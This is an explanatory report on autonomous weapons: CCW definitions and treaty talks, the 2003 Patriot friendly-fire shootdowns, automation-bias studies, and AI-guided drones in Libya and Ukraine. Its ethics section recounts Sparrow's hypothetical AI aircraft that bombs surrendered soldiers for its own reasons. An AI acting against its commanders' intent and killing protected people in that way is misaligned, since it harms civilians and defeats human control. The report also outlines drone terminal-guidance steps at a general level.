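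In a position paper of April 2018, China proposed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and existing law would almost certainly forbid its use. China could therefore support a ban on using these weapons, as it did that month, without giving up much. At the September 2026 meeting, it took a more general position and backed the continued development of rules within the CCW.

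### One munition and one program under each definition

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles and then crashes into its target, over a square area ten kilometres across. The drone compares its camera images with a stored profile of a tank and dives at the first match without anyone checking the picture. The Israeli Harpy, an existing weapon, works in a similar way but detects radar signals. According to Sari, it compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation.

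Suppose also that a program at the same army's headquarters combines drone video and intercepted calls into a ranked list of targets. An officer reads the list and orders strikes with ordinary artillery.

| Definition | Munition sent to find any tank | Software that only lists targets |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Covered | Not covered |
| Red Cross | Covered, and legal under strict conditions | Not covered |
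| Stop Killer Robots | Covered, and legal only with meaningful human control | Not covered, though the campaign objects to it |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Covered | Not covered |
| Geneva text, September 2026 | Covered | Not by itself, but possibly as part of a larger system |
| Russia, earlier working papers | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| China, 2018 | Not covered | Not covered |

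Most of these definitions fairly clearly cover the munition, because the operator chose only a category of target and a place, and the weapon selected the particular tank. The September text also requires loss of life, which an attack on a crewed tank can cause. Under the June exception, a government might try to argue that "all tanks in the box" is a specific group of targets. That argument would be weak, since nobody knows at launch which tanks are there, or whether there are any.

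Russia's working papers have described these weapons as fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance", which seems to exclude a munition that destroys itself. The features China listed in 2018 also exclude it, both because it only attacks things that look like tanks and because it doesn't learn. If it has an abort command, that would be enough on its own to exclude it.

The software falls outside every definition because an officer decides whether to strike the targets it lists. The UN disarmament office's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* likewise treats software that points out objects to a human operator as merely assistance.

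The answer would change under the September text if the army connected the list to the munitions and removed the officer. The program and the munitions would then identify, select and engage targets while "operating together". Sari thinks that, even with the officer in place, a literal reading might cover a component because it is *capable* of contributing to an autonomous attack. It is unclear whether states meant this. If they did, the new wording could cover some of the software that the talks have so far left aside.

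### Is existing law enough?

Those who answer yes can reasonably point out that humanitarian law applies to every weapon and already forbids attacking civilians or using weapons that nobody can aim. Most of the prohibitions in the December text repeat those rules. A treaty that only repeated them would ban nothing new, and an army that ignores the existing rules might ignore the treaty as well.

Lawyers who accept that the law applies still disagree about what it requires, even for the tank-hunting munition. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The Red Cross holds that the user must complete this check before activating the weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible when the weapon picks the target, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack and no one knows at launch which object that will be. The commander can verify in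 advance that tanks of a certain model are military objectives, but not that the object the munition later detects is one of those tanks.

If Sari is right, part of the duty remains after launch, and either a person must stay involved or the machine must do some of the checking. The disagreement also affects the assessment of proportionality, which depends on first establishing that the target is military. Existing law doesn't clearly settle the disagreement, and states that settle it for themselves will reach different answers. Austria gave this as a reason for a treaty when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches".

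A ban on weapons that target people would also need new law. Soldiers are lawful targets, so a weapon that could reliably recognise them and spare those who surrender or are wounded might comply with the current rules, even if people object to it on grounds of human dignity.

The case for new rules is therefore strong on timing, on limits of area and duration, and on anti-personnel weapons, which are the points where the Geneva text is weakest. Its December version recommended limits but gave no numbers, and it did not prohibit attacks on people. Russia's argument that existing law is enough is stronger against a treaty based on such a text than against the treaty the Red Cross wants.

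### Who supports a treaty

Supporters of a treaty often cite large majorities, but the figures measure different things. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, including some that are not parties to the CCW and have no vote there. During the November conference the campaign published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 as supporting *or open to* negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

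A narrower count includes only states that would negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries saying they would do so. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the campaign's monitoring team, so all these counts come from an advocate of a treaty. The count of 42 is the easiest to check, because those states signed up to a single statement.

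In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution set up further consultations, so a state could vote for it without wanting a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what to do with the Group's text. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked states in 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

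*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the week in detail from the point of view of someone who wanted a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

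On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen in the closed meeting, although few people seemed to know what that was. Overnight, the supporters of a treaty gave up one point after another. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

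The conference gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and that decision will again require consensus. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

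JURIST and Løvold both hold the United States and Russia responsible. The evidence against Russia is more specific, because Løvold names the words it reportedly refused on the last night of the talks. He describes a more general US effort to weaken the text, which fits the country's stated preference for voluntary norms. Because Russia refused a treaty mandate, the United States never had to block one alone, and it is hard to know whether it would have.

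The Swiss assessment has some merit, since the Group now has an agreed text and is supposed to turn it into an instrument. But the main disagreement is still over the nature of that instrument, which the parties also left open in 2023. Austria had warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not settle what the last one had left unresolved.

### Ways around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW offers another procedure. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (currently 65) agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties among the states willing to negotiate on the Group's text, so the proposal would fall short if two of them withheld support and no others joined. Even if the conference met, opponents who attended could try to claim a veto there too, because Article 8 provides for adopting new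 protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus.

States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. They did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks had failed to produce a ban, and both treaties prohibit the weapon outright. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could include the ban on targeting people that the Geneva text lacks, but it would probably not bind the countries with the largest programmes.

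## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Most of the autonomous weapons that have been in service for decades are defensive, like the Phalanx gun. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from ARI, a Washington advocacy group on AI policy, also lists the Aegis combat system on navy ships and the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. The Pentagon calls such weapons operator-supervised.

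During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. Official inquiries examined both cases, so they are some of the best evidence of how well human supervision of an autonomous weapon works.

### How a Patriot battery classifies a track

Eighteen countries operate the Patriot system, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track", and a computer compares the track's flight profile with stored criteria for different threats. These include ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars and so threaten the battery itself.

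The battery also sends out a radio signal, to which a friendly aircraft should automatically reply with a code. This system is called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). In 2003 coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Missiles don't reply, so the lack of a reply counts as evidence that the object is hostile. The crew sees only a symbol on a screen that shows how the computer has classified the object.

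According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, although the crew can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the system.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley thinks the Army came home from that war too pleased with the system and began to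 rely on the automatic mode without question.

The time a crew has to object depends on the target. In the first 2003 incident, the crew had about a minute. In the second, the battery fired a few seconds after its launchers became active.

### The British Tornado, 23 March 2003

A Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado at 2.48 in the morning local time, while the aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, the Tornado's flight path as it began its descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. Like a landmine that a tractor can set off, the Patriot therefore had a target profile that fitted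 things it was not meant to hit. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The battery then queried the aircraft and got no reply. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's IFF before engine start, but the board concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft with a broken IFF. The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could ask for only one of the two replies. The board thought this made the accident more likely, though a power failure might have disabled both modes.

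The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died instantly.

The crew could not have learned from their screen that the aircraft was friendly, but people elsewhere might have been able to tell them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

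The Patriot crew could also have waited, and the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them. The Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and they had little practice at spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules.

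The British summary says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley links both incidents to reliance on the automatic mode, so it is not quite clear whether the crew approved the shot or only failed to stop it. Whether they were in the loop or on the loop made little difference here, because they believed the symbol.

### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any battery fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. This safeguard failed ten days later.

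Two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier after bombing Baghdad. According to Central Command's account in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected an apparent missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. Each report made the other operators more confident. Their agreement was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, since both batteries used the same kind of equipment and could make the same mistake.

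Hawley writes that there was no missile and that radar interference had produced a false track. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the computer fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on one of the jets, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

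According to Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, supports Hawley on the timing. It reports that an operator ordered the batteries to switch to "operate" and the system engaged a few seconds later, though in its account the computer had misclassified the jet itself rather than a phantom. If Hawley is right about what the command centre ordered, nobody there meant to fire at that moment.

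These operators had more information available than those who shot down the Tornado. An early-warning aircraft was already tracking both jets as friendly. The Patriots were also tracking them, but as unknown aircraft, and the two sets of tracks had not been matched. CNA says the operator had not been monitoring the available information and did not examine the suspect track before giving the order. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had also broken standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details.

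According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war. Patriot had done well as a missile defence. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

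The board found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the early-warning aircraft did not reliably share what they detected. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

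To see why this ratio matters, suppose the computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms against nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. Trusting every alarm would be reckless in the first war and fairly sensible in the second, even though the software would be equally accurate in both.

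The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make it possible.

### What a supervising human adds

Hawley doubts that more supervision is enough. After the war, an Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says people are very bad at this. They stop watching closely when nothing happens for a long time, and they are slow to work out what is going on when something does. He argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. The Army started teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

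A person is most useful as a check on software when they have information the software lacks. A Soviet officer who distrusted a missile alarm in 1983 had reasons for doubt that were independent of the alarm. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent reasons to doubt their system.

People also make such mistakes without much help from software. CNA attributes 17 percent of US casualties in the major combat of 2003 to friendly fire. In one case, American pilots near Basra saw orange objects on a column of vehicles and wondered if they were panels marking friendly forces. A controller told them no friendly forces were nearby, so they decided the objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Navy investigators blamed a series of missteps and a long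 pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

CNA concludes that human control does more good when people plan operations and set up weapons than when they decide whether to fire. The Tornado case supports this, because tighter criteria, a working data link or a route that avoided the batteries would each have been a better safeguard than a crew with a misleading screen and one minute to decide.

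### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how often people accept a wrong answer from a machine, which the inquiries cannot show. This also matters for soldiers who check target lists. The researchers gave a simplified version of the crews' task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

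After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds. They had 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

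The main result was that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers when the advice came from an AI. They did so 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that beginners distrust AI, a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and more knowledge corrects this. People also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested, and generally less often if they had done well when practicing the task.

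The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks because it shows how often people switched answers, and switching to a correct answer is not a bias. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, so the figure for experts depends on relatively few people. The researchers also did not assign participants' backgrounds, so other differences between participants could explain the result. None of the participants made their decisions under missile attack.

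A newer paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from the earlier study who did the same task and were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, against 9.0 percent for the civilians. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

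Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians switched at almost the same rate for both. But the two groups were about equally likely to "reject" correct advice, at roughly 44 and 45 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper counts everyone who did not switch, including, judging by the number of rounds, people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

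The lower rate of wrong switches is encouraging, but it may not be due to military training. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and were much better at the practice task. The paper adjusts for practice scores but can't rule out other differences between the groups. The cadets were also students, not operators at the end of a long shift. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army can cause the same errors by ordering its staff to trust a system more than it deserves, which is close to what happened with Patriot. Even a cadet who responds sensibly to a "well tested" label would be misled if the label was wrong.

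Crews can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The case for automatic fire

Defenders of these weapons reply that no crew could approve each shot quickly enough to stop a large ballistic missile attack. Hawley agrees, despite his criticisms, and adds that a crew that interfered too much could let some missiles through. Caution also created a risk after the F/A-18 incident, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, although Iraq happened to fire no more of them.

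Large missile and drone attacks are now common. The Conway Daily Sun describes daily Iranian missile and drone attacks on Israel and Gulf countries in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes, and an earlier raid on Israel with hundreds of missiles and drones. In October 2023, Hamas overwhelmed Israel's Iron Dome defences with thousands of rockets. Trevithick (2025) reports in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* that the US Army calls its Patriot force its "most stressed force element" and plans to add four battalions, an increase of about a quarter.

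This is a good reason to have an automatic mode, but a poor reason to leave it on when there are few missiles and thousands of friendly flights, as in 2003. The choice is harder when a salvo arrives while friendly aircraft fill the same sky, as the Defense Science Board expected in future wars. Leaving automatic mode on may then shoot down friendly aircraft, while turning it off may let missiles through. Reliable IFF and shared tracks would reduce the risk to friendly aircraft without slowing the crew down.

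## Attack drones in Libya and Ukraine

Attack drones strike people and vehicles on the ground. The cases that people cite most often as examples of machines choosing whom to attack come from the wars in Libya and Ukraine. In 2021, a Turkish drone used in Libya, the Kargu-2, became known as possibly the first robot to hunt down and kill a person, though the evidence is very thin. There is better evidence from Ukraine, where both armies use AI on their drones, but mostly to finish an attack that a human pilot has begun.

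### Two paragraphs in a UN report

The UN Security Council restricted arms deliveries to Libya in 2011, and a panel of independent experts looks for violations. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) published a 548-page report. Two of its paragraphs describe the use of drones in Operation Peace Storm, an offensive that the government in Tripoli launched in March 2020, with Turkish help, against the forces of General Khalifa Haftar.

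The Panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It named the Kargu-2 as one such system and also mentioned other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

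The word "or" in this passage leaves it unclear which weapon hit which convoy, and remotely piloted aircraft might account for all the strikes. The Panel gave no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2. A weapon that doesn't *require* a data link may still have had one, and operators can fly the Kargu-2 manually, as KPBS (2021) noted. Even a missing link wouldn't show that the drone chose its own target, since a drone can finish an attack without one after a person has picked the target, although the word "find" suggests that the Panel meant more than that. The two paragraphs refer to an annex on the weapon but cite no source for how anyone used it.

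The report's table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 as a transfer by Turkey, identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. The Panel had to establish that the transfer took place. The same table lists the Israeli Harpy, which is the clearer case of an autonomous weapon reaching Libya, although it targets radars rather than people.

The "significant casualties" the report mentions were Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, mistook them for losses among Haftar's forces.

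The story reached a wide audience about two months after the report came out. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and added "if confirmed" a sentence later. KPBS quoted the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who had written that if anyone died in an autonomous attack, it was probably the first known case. The New York Times used "may" in its headline, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, and pointed out that the Panel had not mentioned casualties from the attack. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, made a similar point. Most of these writers hedged, but readers are more likely to remember the claim that a robot had killed someone for the first time than the qualifications attached to it.

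We may never know what happened. Someone under attack could hardly have known whether the drone had an operator, because "an autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one", as UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* puts it. Proof would have to come from the drone's software or from the people who launched it.

### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

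Pilots steer many of the small attack drones in Ukraine by live video over a radio link. Jammers drown out that link with radio noise, often just as the drone nears a defended target. The usual remedy is terminal guidance, also called last-mile guidance, in which a computer on the drone takes over for the end of the flight.

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area and watches the picture from its camera.
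2. The pilot picks a target on the screen. Software may help by drawing a box around anything that resembles a vehicle. One user quoted in Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report on Ukrainian forces, says the AI can mark a target a kilometre away before the pilot sees it.
3. The pilot locks on, and the computer stores what that patch of the picture looks like.
4. Jamming, or a hill between pilot and drone, cuts the link. Without guidance the drone would now probably miss or crash.
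5. The computer searches each new frame for the stored pattern and steers towards it. If the pattern drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left.
6. The drone hits the target, or loses it behind smoke or among similar objects. Without a link, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

A Ukrainian pilot with the callsign Mex described such a strike in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). His target, apparently a Russian tank, was 20 kilometres away, and he said his unit could not have hit it without the extra guidance. Because a person chose the target, the drone was semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms, even though nobody was steering it when it struck.

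Long-range drones also have to navigate to the target area, often where jamming has made satellite positioning useless. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, cited in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), the software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land below with satellite images loaded before take-off. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched camera images to stored scenes in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. A drone that flies without radio or satellite signals may therefore still be heading for a place a person chose.

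### A drone that searches for its own target

A self-targeting drone has no pilot to carry out steps 2 and 3. Before launch, people train its software on thousands of images until it can recognise a category, such as military trucks. Once sent to an area, the drone attacks something there that fits the category.

Both kinds of drone can use the same camera and computer. They differ in their software and in when a person chooses the target, so even with the wreckage, investigators can tell which kind it was only if they can read the code. Some cases fall in between. A pilot who locks on to a box that the AI has drawn around a distant smudge has formally selected the target, but is relying on the AI to identify it. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to worry about that reliance.

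Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, and its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A Ukrainian announcement about "autonomous systems" may therefore refer to drones that a pilot controls for the entire flight.

### What the two armies have fielded

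In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, still thought that drones with machine vision generally needed an operator to identify targets, as it wrote in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Terminal guidance nevertheless spread quickly. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range Ukrainian drones and to 2026 on medium-range winged drones.

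The largest specific figure is for one of those winged drones, the Hornet, which can fly more than 200 kilometres. A single unnamed defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had launched over 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in about three months (more than 100 a day), and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes describes the Hornet's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but this doesn't show how often, if ever, Ukrainian crews let it choose a target.

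The best-known estimate, from CSIS, put the hit rate at 10 to 20 percent for drones that a pilot steers all the way, and at 70 to 80 percent for drones that navigate the last stretch themselves. An army needs about seven drones per hit at 15 percent, and fewer than one and a half at 75 percent. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and the benefit must depend on how heavy the jamming is. But a pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with moving vehicles on rough ground.

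Most of what outsiders know about Russian drones comes from Ukrainians who take apart the wreckage. On that basis, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Captured examples lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but carried a computer powerful enough to recognise objects. Ukrainians also saw V2Us select targets and fly in groups, apparently by recognising markings on one another. This is fairly good evidence that no pilot was in control, but weaker evidence that the drones chose their own targets, because someone watching a drone turn towards a truck can't tell whether a picture of that truck was loaded beforehand.

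### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Three days earlier, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) had cited a Ukrainian commentator known as "Flash", who said Russia was using an autonomous version of the Molniya in the city on a large scale.

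The fullest account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, by the New York Times reporter Kramer (2026). According to the Ukrainian officers and experts he interviewed, operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. There it was meant to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank, from those it had been trained to recognise, but it crashed into a wall on the way.

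The Ukrainians reached this conclusion partly because the drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, in Molniyas that had come down in the city. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that killed the three people was not encrypted, so experts could examine its stored terrain images and the code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

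Of these clues, only the code shows that the drone could recognise and choose something to hit, and only the Ukrainian side has described the code. Radio silence and a missing antenna would also fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates, and the terrain images could be there purely for navigation. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. The Russian news outlet Meduza (2026) pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relies on the Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

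The account is probably right that no pilot was flying the drone and that Russia is testing software that recognises targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the strike would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. But "guided entirely by AI" overstates the machine's role, because people chose the petrol station. If the account is correct, the drone selected only which part of the site to hit, and it was probably not aiming at the people who died.

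### Ukraine's tests

The most direct claim that machines have selected and killed people concerns Ukrainian drones. A Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist that ten quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, flew towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes this as a one-off test and adds that Ukraine's rules don't allow full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The journal's later article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, calls the drones' setting "Terminator mode", and treats the claim as unconfirmed.

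If the story is true, it is a much better candidate for the first killing by an autonomous drone than anything in the Libya report, because it includes a place, an approximate date and a number of dead. But it comes from a company that makes drones and may benefit from a reputation for advanced ones. It is also unclear how anyone knew afterwards which two soldiers the quadcopters had killed.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, has also said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Meduza, nobody has reported any deaths from those tests.

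### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Philosophers were debating machines that choose whom to kill well before the drone attacks in Libya and Ukraine. In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The AI does this for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. It would be a war crime if people had done it, so Sparrow asked who should stand trial.

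Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine itself could be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and the more it learns for itself, the less they control what it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up child does. The commander ordered the mission, but that order didn't determine the choice of target. The machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such a weapon is unethical.

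Sparrow meant his argument for machines with a great deal of freedom, not for weapons whose behaviour their users can largely foresee, and the drones in these two wars seem to be of the second kind. Whoever sent out the quadcopters to destroy everything they met could expect them to kill anyone in their path. In the Zaporizhzhia case, somebody loaded the location of a petrol station, normally a civilian object, and somebody else trained the software on propane tanks. Both could foresee that people would be standing nearby. It may be impossible to bring them to court, but that is because they are in Russia, and a pilot would be just as hard to reach.

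A smaller responsibility gap remains because nobody can fully predict what a trained model will respond to. One of these drones might attack a school's water tank after mistaking it for a propane tank, and it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for that particular mistake. But commanders know that mistakes of this kind will happen, and they can be held responsible for accepting the risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow along these lines in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), arguing that what matters is whether the risk falls fairly on the people exposed to it.

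In Libya, a more mundane problem seems more urgent, because outsiders don't know who launched which drone at whom, or in what mode, and so can't begin to assign blame. Machines can keep records that would help. The unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia apparently preserved better evidence of its users' intentions than a pilot's testimony would have.

### The dignity argument

Some critics would object to a killer robot even if it never made a mistake and someone was always held responsible for its actions. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, argued in 2012 that no one may be killed unless a person has first considered whether to kill them. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, made a related argument in his 2013 report. A machine doesn't understand death. Its software uses measurements to decide whether the person in front of the camera fits a category, and Heyns thought that killing people on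 that basis denied their worth as human beings.

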